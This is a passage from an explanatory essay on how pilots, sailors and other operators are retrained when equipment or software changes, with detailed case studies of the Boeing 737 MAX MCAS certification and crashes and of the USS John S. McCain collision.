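The overall figure is an average of the ten results, weighted by each task's share of the newcomers' learning time (here, 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × (−60%) = 39%). It doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital that looked only at this figure would correctly conclude that experienced nurses can take a shorter course, but it might shorten the course by dropping the emergency drill, the part they need more than the newcomers do.

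The FAA's T2 test can also miss a reversed action if none of the test's manoeuvres requires it. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) say the agency's tests usually involve two or three crews in addition to its own pilots.

Emergencies also leave little time to notice the mistake. The same review describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two or three seconds to notice an urgent message, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it. Airlines drill emergency actions so that pilots can respond without working out what to do, and a well-drilled pilot whose aircraft has changed may therefore be quicker to do the wrong thing. In early simulations of a collision-warning system, pilots also took longer than normal to obey an instruction that reversed the previous one, such as "climb"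 after "descend". Those reversals came within a single encounter, so the experiments did not directly test habits built up over years, but such habits are unlikely to be easier to reverse.

### Pilots who go back and forth

Someone who switches to a new version once can eventually forget the old one, but pilots in a mixed fleet must keep both sets of habits and use the right set each day.

Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes Gulfstream pilots who routinely flew six aircraft. In five of the aircraft, the glideslope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path, was on the left of the instrument instead of in its standard place. In four of those five, an indicator on the right showed whether the aircraft was flying too fast or too slow. A pilot used to finding the descent path on the right could therefore look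 there and see the speed indicator instead. This difference is easy to overlook because it is small.

Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, assessed such differences one at a time. For pilots flying both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777, they separated the differences that could lead to critical mistakes from those with minor consequences. They recommended further testing of the critical differences and examined them in a study over time, using video recordings. The minor ones became points to consider when writing procedures and training. Assessing each difference separately avoids the problem with averages, where many harmless similarities can hide one dangerous difference.

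Large differences also cause trouble. Norman Gionet, who helped write a guide for the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), gives the example of a company that flies both Gulfstream and Falcon aircraft. In NBAA's *Managing Risks in Diverse Fleet* (2025), he calls their cockpits "completely different" and says recorded flight data often shows departures from standard procedures. Knowing how much of this comes from switching would require the same data from pilots who fly only one of the types. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, says in *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) that it does not support mixed fleets at all, because it thinks pilots who face so many variations struggle to stay highly competent.

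Regulators have little research on this question. Cardosi and colleagues found only one useful article on common type ratings, written by Braune in 1989. Braune wanted regulators to compare emergency procedures, especially the actions crews must take immediately from memory. He allowed abnormal procedures to differ where the design required it, as long as pilots couldn't confuse them. He wanted routine procedures to match more closely because pilots perform them by rote. His list of things to compare also included handling, flight deck layout, and controls and displays. Cardosi and colleagues add that an assessment today must consider automated functions, which can differ between two cockpits that look alike.

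### Mode errors and automation surprises

A single machine can create the same confusion if it has several modes, or settings in which it treats the same input differently. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out while the device is in another. It attributes the error jointly to a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets one input in two ways. The update switched the invented pump from its milligram mode to its millilitre mode, and the nurse kept typing as if it were still in milligram mode.

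Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied the problem in airliners, where the flight management computer and autopilot offer pilots many ways to do the same job. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they argue that this flexibility makes more work for pilots, who have to know more about the system to choose the right mode and then keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing. The extra work also tends to come at a bad time. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) includes an essay by Woods on technology that makes new demands on people mainly when they are already busy or when the stakes are highest.

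An update can add a mode, change what an existing mode does, or change when the system switches modes by itself. A new mode usually comes with a new label. The other two changes can leave the labels the same, so the operator may read the display correctly and still expect the wrong behaviour.

An automation surprise happens when a system does something the operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Cardosi and colleagues describe a 2015 simulator experiment in which Dehais and colleagues produced one. Air traffic control told pilots to speed up and to descend 5,000 feet at a rate of at least 1,000 feet a minute. Doing both would have taken the aircraft beyond an acceptable speed, so the automation levelled it off. Nine of the 16 pilots didn't expect this. Only seven worked out what was happening and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the researchers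 added cues that identified the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded appropriately, and sooner.

The pilots came from a French aerospace school and had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automated functions. Nobody analysed whether experience made a difference. Even so, going from seven correct responses to all of them is a large improvement to get from a display. A cue like this lets the operator see behaviour that would otherwise be hidden. Where a designer can add one, it may help more than a lesson the operator has to remember months later.

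### How people and software differ after a change

Operators still have their old habits after learning new ones. An old habit is most likely to return under stress or surprise, which make it harder to work out what a situation requires. Software changes as soon as someone installs the new version, and ordinary software doesn't tend to revert to its old behaviour under heavy load. A retrained AI model may keep much of its predecessor's behaviour, but it doesn't keep the old version to fall back on.

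Cardosi and colleagues point out that mechanical and electrical components should perform the same way under the same conditions, but people won't, and that no single pilot can represent all the others. They think it is misguided to estimate an error rate for flight crews as engineers do for parts.

Variation among staff makes training harder to plan, but it offers some protection. On a ward with twenty nurses, one may misread the new dose unit while another notices the mistake. Twenty pumps with the same faulty software, however, will all make the same error in the same circumstances. Copies of an AI model can answer the same question differently, but they share the same weaknesses. An update can therefore introduce a fault everywhere on the same day, while staff adapt to it one by one.

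Human skill also fades without practice, though some parts fade much faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues pooled many retention studies in 1998 and found a similar pattern. Losses grew with time since the last practice and were greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones.

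Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. Their hand-flying was rusty but largely intact. They had the clearest trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

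The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. All 16 had practised with the older radio beacons early in their careers, but none had recently. Fifteen could still tune a beacon and reach it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. One of the 16 made no errors.

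The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly turned off the system that normally announces such faults. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed something was wrong, yet 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning sounded.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred the loss of skill instead of measuring it. Some of the 16 pilots might always have been poor at diagnosing faults. About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The result fits the researchers' explanation that pilots keep these skills by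 following what the automation does and lose them when they let it run unattended, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that inattentive people make more mistakes.

Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible medical example in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied doctors at Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI afterwards. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of patients after the introduction.

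The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres were also busier by then, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are hurried. The comparison covered only months, which seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to having AI help. A hospital would still have reason to worry, since adenomas go unnoticed either way, but a reminder that the AI is off might be enough to fix a lapse in attention, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need practice.

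### When to train and when to check again

If procedural knowledge can deteriorate within four months, a course held six months before an update is too early, at least without a refresher. Operators also need practice before they first use the new version for real work, because the old habit is likely to be strongest then. This leaves a fairly short period for training before that first use.

Operators then learn some of the change through daily use. Nurses who type doses every shift will get used to a new unit if something shows them their mistakes, but not to a reversed emergency dial that they never touch. Repeat checks are most useful for rare, important actions that the update has changed. Casner and colleagues conclude that cognitive skills need more frequent practice than manual skills. American flying rules make a similar distinction. A pilot may still fly alone by sight after almost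 two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Those limits are for people who have stopped flying, so they give only a rough idea of how often to check people who use a new version every day.

The content of a check matters as much as its date. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams with 18 Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies came up as they had in training, but they often struggled when the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways. An operator could likewise pass the same test of an update every year and still struggle on an ordinary shift. Variety helps, but only within limits. A 2022 study by Landman and colleagues, cited by Pennings and colleagues, found that too little or too much variation in practice could produce negative transfer.

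A rollback needs as much attention as the update. Once operators have learned the new version, restoring the old one reverses the emergency dial again, and the operators who trained hardest for the update have the most to unlearn.

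## What happens when a change in behaviour is classed as minor?

At worst, pilots first encounter the changed behaviour in flight, without knowing that it exists. In October 2018, the crew of a Boeing 737 MAX struggled against MCAS, a flight-control function that their manual did not explain, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA had required Level B training, which needs no simulator, for pilots moving to the MAX from its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). MCAS had been removed from the list of differences between the two aircraft.

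Much of what the public knows about how this happened comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and are openly critical of Boeing, but they quote the company's emails at length and include its replies.

### What MCAS did

Boeing began the MAX in 2011 as a modified NG because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320. The new engines were too big to fit under the NG's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding power could pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened where FAA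 rules require a smooth force.

Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. This software tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor reports a high angle of attack. The MAX has two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS still pushed the nose down.

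According to the FAA's (2020) summary of its review of the aircraft, the pilot would use an electric trim switch to bring the nose back up. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later, if the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of where it already was. If each push is 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses 1.5, the stabiliser moves one degree further out of position each round, so it is four degrees out after four rounds. Eventually the pilots can no longer hold the nose up with the elevators, the hinged surfaces that the control column moves.

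Boeing's original design for MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The company had already fitted a gentler function of the same name to the KC-46A, a US Air Force refuelling tanker.

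| | Tanker | MAX at the time of the crashes | MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Repetition | Once per activation | Again and again while the sensor read high | Once each time the angle becomes high |
| Strength | Limited, so easier for pilots to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees per push, with no limit on the total | Stops while pilots still have enough control of the nose |

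A tanker pilot could also switch MCAS off by pulling back on the control column, whereas a MAX pilot had to carry out an emergency procedure. Someone who knew only the name could therefore have been quite wrong about what the MAX version would do.

### Level B as a design requirement

Under the FAA's method, the board sets the training level after pilots fly the tests. Boeing chose the level it wanted years earlier and designed the aircraft to get it. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, confirmed to the committee that Level B "was a design objective". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

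In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It also promised to cover some of the airline's training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The committee puts Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but that seems to include 115 aircraft Southwest only had an option to buy. Without them, the figure would be about $280 million.

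Simulators were also scarce. At the start of 2020 American Airlines had 4,200 pilots for its 737s and one MAX simulator. If two pilots at a time spent two hours in it, training them all would take 4,200 hours, or 175 days of round-the-clock use. The shortage was a good reason to avoid unnecessary simulator training, but Boeing couldn't tell from it whether pilots needed the training.

The aim also affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. In February 2013 employees discussed adding synthetic airspeed, which estimates the aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite positioning, when the normal instruments fail. Boeing's 787 already had it. A technical pilot replied that making it standard would drastically change an emergency checklist that pilots know by heart, and "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". Management rejected the idea over cost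 and training. Synthetic airspeed is calculated partly from the angle of attack, so losing the synthetic reading can also indicate that a sensor has failed. The committee's staff think the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue, though nobody can know whether they would have understood it in time.

Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the MAX programme, told the committee that the point of Level B was safety. Pilots might fly an NG and a MAX on the same day, and if the two felt alike, they would not have to remember which one they were in. Research on mixed fleets gives this argument some support. But two aircraft can feel alike because software in one compensates for a difference, and the pilot then has to know what happens when that software goes wrong.

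In May 2015 the FAA group in Seattle responsible for the MAX's training requirements wrote that it disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator or other training device. It listed six systems that might require more training and thought that one of them, which adjusts lift directly, would need a full flight simulator. MCAS was not on the list. Boeing eventually satisfied the group about all six, and on 17 August 2016, after test flights, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours.

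### How MCAS dropped out of the tables

In May 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser automatically as speed changes, and MCAS is technically part of it. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

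Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and described it as new. FAA staff also saw the stronger version working during certification flights. The committee's staff accept much of this but cite an international panel of regulators, which found that Boeing gave the information in fragments to separate groups. The FAA staff who decided on training did not learn of the 2016 redesign until after the first crash.

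At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the MAX's leaders approved the redesign of MCAS. At 11.16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. This was a fair description of the original design, and the official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

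In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables as well. In January 2019, three months after the first crash, Boeing was still telling the FAA that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills, abilities or flight safety. The FAA assigns no level to a difference that meets that condition. In effect, Boeing put MCAS below Level A, which at least requires an airline to send its pilots a notice.

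### What Boeing expected of pilots, and what happened

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards its limit. In its guidance, the FAA presumes that pilots will recognise that fault and complete the procedure for it within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later recorded this slow reaction alongside a typical one of about four seconds, but did not report the slow one to the FAA, on the grounds that no rule required it to.

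Boeing had some evidence for its four seconds, but a typical reaction time is the wrong figure to rely on when a slow reaction can destroy the aircraft. The test pilot also seems to have had an easier task than an airline crew would. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not considered all the other alarms that might come with a sensor failure, either in its safety assessment or in its simulator tests. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall and corrupted the displayed speed and altitude. MCAS also stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, then started again five seconds later, so a pilot could easily think the correction had worked.

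In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer foresaw that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not think it was a safety matter. Those at a review meeting that month decided against a redesign.

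On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

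Boeing responded with a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a separate message on 10 November. These written notices were roughly what pilots would have got at Level A.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The committee's staff say the pilots correctly diagnosed the problem. They cut the power to the trim motor but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

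### Was it the design, the training or the crews?

Officials at Boeing and the FAA blamed the pilots. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a one-off and attributed it to poor pilot performance. There is some evidence that the pilots' actions mattered. The day before that crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, cut the trim power and landed safely. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the increasing speed made the stabiliser harder to move by hand.

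The successful flight doesn't show that most crews would have recovered, especially since that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should consider whether pilots can cope with a failure without exceptional skill or strength, and a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had not coped in time. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress that an airliner also has to suit the pilots of every airline that buys it.

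Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have practised with MCAS and its failures in a simulator, so that they could form an accurate mental model of it. Such practice would probably have helped, but a higher training level for the MAX as a whole would not have guaranteed practice with MCAS. If the FAA had insisted on a simulator because of the six systems it was worried about, pilots would have practised with those six, and the sessions would have included a failed sensor activating MCAS only if somebody had thought of it.

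The design accounts for more than either of these. Both crews had to deal with a function that relied on one sensor, could repeat without limit and grew harder to overcome each time. Failing to classify MCAS properly helped keep that design in place. If the table had listed MCAS, the board would have had a reason to ask what the function did when its sensor was wrong. An honest answer would have revealed a fault that training, whether on a computer or in a simulator, should not have had to make up for.

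### Training for the return to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020. As the first part of the FAA's remedy, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle became high, and leave pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. Boeing also added a monitor that detects false stabiliser commands from the flight computers and shuts them down. The FAA now required that a safe flight should not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, whereas Boeing had relied on a response within four seconds.

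The FAA required new training anyway, because a failed sensor can still produce false warnings. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures. Before flying the MAX again, pilots had to study the changes and practise in a full flight simulator. The session included handling a runaway stabiliser, moving the stabiliser by hand, and responding to a sensor failure that made the airspeed readings unreliable.

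Boeing had dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. According to a New York Times article that the committee cites, recent simulator tests had shown pilots using the wrong procedures in emergencies. A Flight Standardization Board then evaluated the new procedures and training, partly in a joint exercise with regulators from Canada, Brazil and Europe. Over the whole review, the FAA spent about 50 hours on its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. Most of the evidence therefore still came from Boeing. But the FAA kept every approval connected with the MCAS changes, whereas during the original certification it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

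### Would the newer rules have caught it?

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, the act added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluations of human factors, meaning how people use the aircraft. The FAA revised its training guidance in 2025, partly in response.

The change in that guidance that would have mattered most is the request that manufacturers disclose any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. MCAS fits that description, so the FAA's training staff would have had it on their list from the beginning, whatever Boeing called it. They would still have needed to hear about the redesign, and Boeing's engineers would have needed to understand their own system. At least one of those engineers may have sincerely told the FAA in June 2016 that MCAS shut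 down when its data was bad.

Boeing would also have found it hard to justify its assumptions about pilots' reactions, as the guidance now calls for, without mentioning the ten-second result. Airline pilots of varied experience now join the tests, which gives the board a better chance of finding slow or confused reactions before the aircraft carries passengers. But even with a varied group, the board would have learned nothing about MCAS if the pilots had flown only with working sensors.

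The FAA's concern about changes that accumulate over a design's life fits the 737 well. The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and Leverkuhn told the committee that Boeing had concluded that the MAX, the NG and the older "classic" 737 were too different for pilots to fly all three interchangeably. However, finding MCAS did not require a review of all the accumulated changes. The NG, the immediately preceding version, did not have MCAS, so a complete comparison with it would have been enough.

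### The 2026 navigation fault

In August 2026 Boeing identified a software fault in some 737 MAX aircraft. Le Journal de l'Aviation explains that the fault appeared after an update to GE Aerospace's flight management software that was meant to correct a different defect. If a crew abandons a landing with the autopilot on and then changes the programmed route, the software can drop out of vertical navigation, the mode that follows the planned climb or descent. The autopilot then switches to a simpler way of controlling pitch, which gives the pilots more to do when they are already busy.

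The FAA held back its certification of the MAX 10, the largest MAX, while it looked into the fault. On 28 September its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that pilots kept control of the aircraft and trained for such situations, and that the remaining question was their workload. On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern. Mint reports that the agency reached this decision because pilots keep full control and the information in front of them is clear and unambiguous. Boeing would send airlines a bulletin on how crews should respond, and the FAA would send its own so that US carriers and foreign regulators knew about it. Boeing and GE Aerospace are working on another update.

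This response most resembles Level A, and the FAA's reasoning fits one of the situations in which it allows that level, when pilots will notice a difference and easily accommodate it. The case is much less alarming than MCAS, which kept taking actions that the pilot had to undo. When vertical navigation drops out, the automation does less and the pilot takes over a task.

Whether Level A is enough depends on whether busy pilots notice the change of mode. A clear display helps, but a pilot may not look at it. Most of the pilots in the French simulator experiment did not work out why the automation had levelled the aircraft off, and even the experienced 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had trouble with abandoned landings. The reasons Mint reports concern what pilots can see and control, not how a group of airline pilots performed when the fault occurred. If nobody has run that test,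 a short one would be worthwhile, and it could be modelled on the FAA's T1, with pilots who know the old software and have not read the bulletin.

There is also a case for keeping the training light, because Boeing intends to remove the fault and pilots who have practised a special response to it may have to unlearn that response after the next update. An airline can avoid the problem by not flying the affected version. Southwest, United, American and Alaska said none of their aircraft had it. United also refused deliveries of new aircraft with the fault, and Southwest said its recent and upcoming deliveries would not have it. But the FAA had certified the smaller MAX 7 with the affected software in August.

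### The MAX 10 and the retrofit deadlines

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on Tuesday 6 October 2026, four days after the decision on the navigation fault. Boeing says the programme involved nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. AVweb describes the aircraft as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, although in 2022 Congress excused the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the act's deadline for a more modern crew-alerting system. In return, Congress required safety changes across the MAX fleet, with deadlines that run from the MAX 10's certification.

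From October 2027 any newly certificated 737 must have a system that deals with false angle-of-attack information, and pilots must have a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly. Both changes address problems the Lion Air crew faced, but until airlines update the last aircraft, a pilot may be able to silence a false stall warning on one flight and not on the next. That control is an interface change, which a pilot can see before take-off. The new handling of false sensor data is a behaviour change, and a pilot who has not practised with it may first encounter it when a sensor fails.

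## How do ships, nuclear plants and air traffic control retrain their operators?

Ships, nuclear plants and air traffic control all retrain operators when equipment changes, but none has anything like the FAA's A-to-E training levels. The organisation that runs the equipment mostly decides how much training a change needs, and the sectors differ in how closely anyone else examines that decision.

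| | Merchant ships (electronic charts) | US nuclear plants | European air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers retraining | An officer joins a ship | The calendar, as well as changes to the plant | A change in the working environment, if a safety assessment finds that controllers need training |
| Who decides how much | The shipping company, within the rules of the country where the ship is registered | The plant's owner, under a programme the regulator approves | The service provider and its training organisation, though the authority approves the course |
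| Practice on a device | Not always | Yes, on a simulator of that plant | Only if the course includes it |
| Checking | No standard test on the particular equipment | A written exam in each cycle of up to two years and an operating test every year | An exam or assessment, which the course must specify |

### Electronic charts

Most large merchant ships now use an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) instead of paper charts. It plots the ship's position on a digital chart and raises an alarm if the course leads into danger. The alarm depends partly on settings an officer enters, such as the safety contour, a depth line the ship should not cross. Manufacturers arrange these settings differently, so an officer who is competent on one system can set up another wrongly without noticing.

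Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, officers on ships with an electronic chart system (ECDIS) train in two steps. They first take a general course, for which the International Maritime Organization's model syllabus allows about 40 hours. The shipping company must then make sure that anyone who joins a ship knows the equipment on board. This second step is called type-specific familiarisation, which in shipping can include hands-on practice. It may be a manufacturer's course, a computer tutorial, or time with a colleague and a checklist.

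Completing training does not ensure that officers can use the equipment. The tanker Ovit ran aground in the Dover Strait in September 2013, and the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that its officers could not use their electronic chart system (ECDIS) effectively, even though they had been trained on it. Their planned route crossed a sandbank, their settings were unsuitable and the audible alarm did not work. Asking one of them to check a route on the screen would probably have been a better test of their ability than looking at their training records.

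The convention's duty also begins when an officer joins a ship. If the company later updates that ship's software, it has only a vaguer duty to identify training needs. Yet updates can change how the system behaves. For example, a new edition of the display standard, which fully replaced the old one in 2017, reduced the number of alarms. That was probably an improvement, but an officer who relied on one of the missing alarms needed to know it was gone.

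### The USS John S. McCain

Warships are exempt from the convention, and the US Navy qualifies sailors under its own system. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering worked throughout, but the crew thought it had failed. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the collision to the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

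A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which has touchscreen controls for steering and thrust. In a ProPublica investigation, Miller, Rose and colleagues describe how the captain came to distrust the system. In August 2017 alone it issued 63 alerts, most about the steering and most quickly fixed. The captain often ran it in backup manual mode, which switched off some of the automation.

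Backup mode also removed a safeguard. In normal mode, steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both had confirmed the transfer. In backup mode, any station could take over steering without the other's agreement, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain thought he was getting more direct control of the ship, and apparently did not realise that he had also made it easier to lose track of who was steering.

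Three of the people on watch were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which was under repair and did not have the new system. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) found that two of them had McCain qualifications dated the day they arrived and had not requalified. One, the boatswain's mate of the watch, was in charge of the sailors at the controls and told investigators that colleagues "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him. The third, who would take over the throttles, had qualified within a few weeks.

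The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* give the sequence almost to the second.

| Time | What happened | What the crew did not realise |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and orders a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" station, to take over speed | |
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm as well, and the rudder centres | The helmsman thinks the steering has failed |
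| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller shaft, but not yet the right | The two throttles are no longer linked |
| 5:22:07 | The lee helmsman, who now has both shafts, slows only the left one | The right shaft is still driving the ship round to the left |
| 5:23:01 to 5:23:27 | Steering passes to a station at the back of the ship, returns to the bridge and goes back again | For part of this time, the rudder order is 33 degrees to the left |
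| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles | |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide | |

Nobody has established who transferred steering control between stations. Three sailors denied touching any control that could have done it. The NTSB thought someone at the lee helm had probably taken the steering by mistake, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. Each station's screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with text only slightly larger than ordinary print. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so when the rudder centred, the ship began to turn left.

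He could have recovered the steering by pressing an emergency button at his own station, and the NTSB thought this would probably have prevented the collision. But many of the crew believed the button sent control to the back of the ship. Late in the emergency, a sailor on the bridge pressed it to send control there, but this took the steering away from the people who had just regained it.

Transferring control of one shaft at a time automatically unlinked the throttles. The written procedures contained no warning of this, and the touchscreen hid it. With a pair of levers, the lee helmsman could have felt that one was further forward than the other. According to the NTSB report, as quoted by Task & Purpose, the touchscreen deprived him of "tactile feedback".

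### Would differences training have been enough?

The Navy's collision report criticises the lack of training to compensate for the differences between the Antietam and the McCain. A Singaporean inquiry reached much the same conclusion, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. These findings don't necessarily mean that the Antietam sailors should have gone through the McCain's full qualification process.

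I'd be wrong to rest much on that process, though, judging by the helmsman.

The helmsman belonged to the McCain's own crew and had qualified on its equipment seven weeks earlier, yet he had steered the ship alone only six times and later said he had no idea what many of the functions did. In *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a commentary on the accident reports, Soule notes that the ship's qualification standard did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of control between stations. The chief petty officer who trained the sailors had received an hour of instruction or less. Even if the Antietam sailors had gone through the full qualification process, they might have been no better prepared than the helmsman.

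A list of differences, with a training level for each, might have helped more. Transferring steering and thrust between stations was a new procedure that sailors needed to practise, so it was presumably at least Level C on the FAA's scale. Level D seems more realistic, because they had to do it while steering through traffic. The Antietam sailors got training closer to Level A. But the list would have helped only if its writer knew what backup mode did, and the Navy's own procedures didn't cover the transfer.

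Poor training was one of several problems. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24 hours. The captain had turned down advice to bring in extra crew earlier, and he rearranged the controls while other ships were close by. The NTSB also found that the design of the touchscreen controls made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman told ProPublica that the system had not played a major role, and blamed complacency and overconfidence, among other things. That account is hard to reconcile with the Navy's decision to replace the throttles.

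### What the Navy changed

The Navy first sent every destroyer written instructions to use one sailor for steering and another for speed whenever the crew used the new system, along with a warning about accidental transfers of control. The McCain's captain had ordered the same division. Making it routine is sensible because crews then don't have to divide the controls for the first time in a crowded strait.

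In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The McCain's captain had signed qualification cards too, so the value of a certificate depends on what sailors have to do before the captain signs it. In 2019 the NTSB recommended more specifically that helmsmen, lee helmsmen and boatswain's mates demonstrate proficiency in every function of the system, including these transfers.

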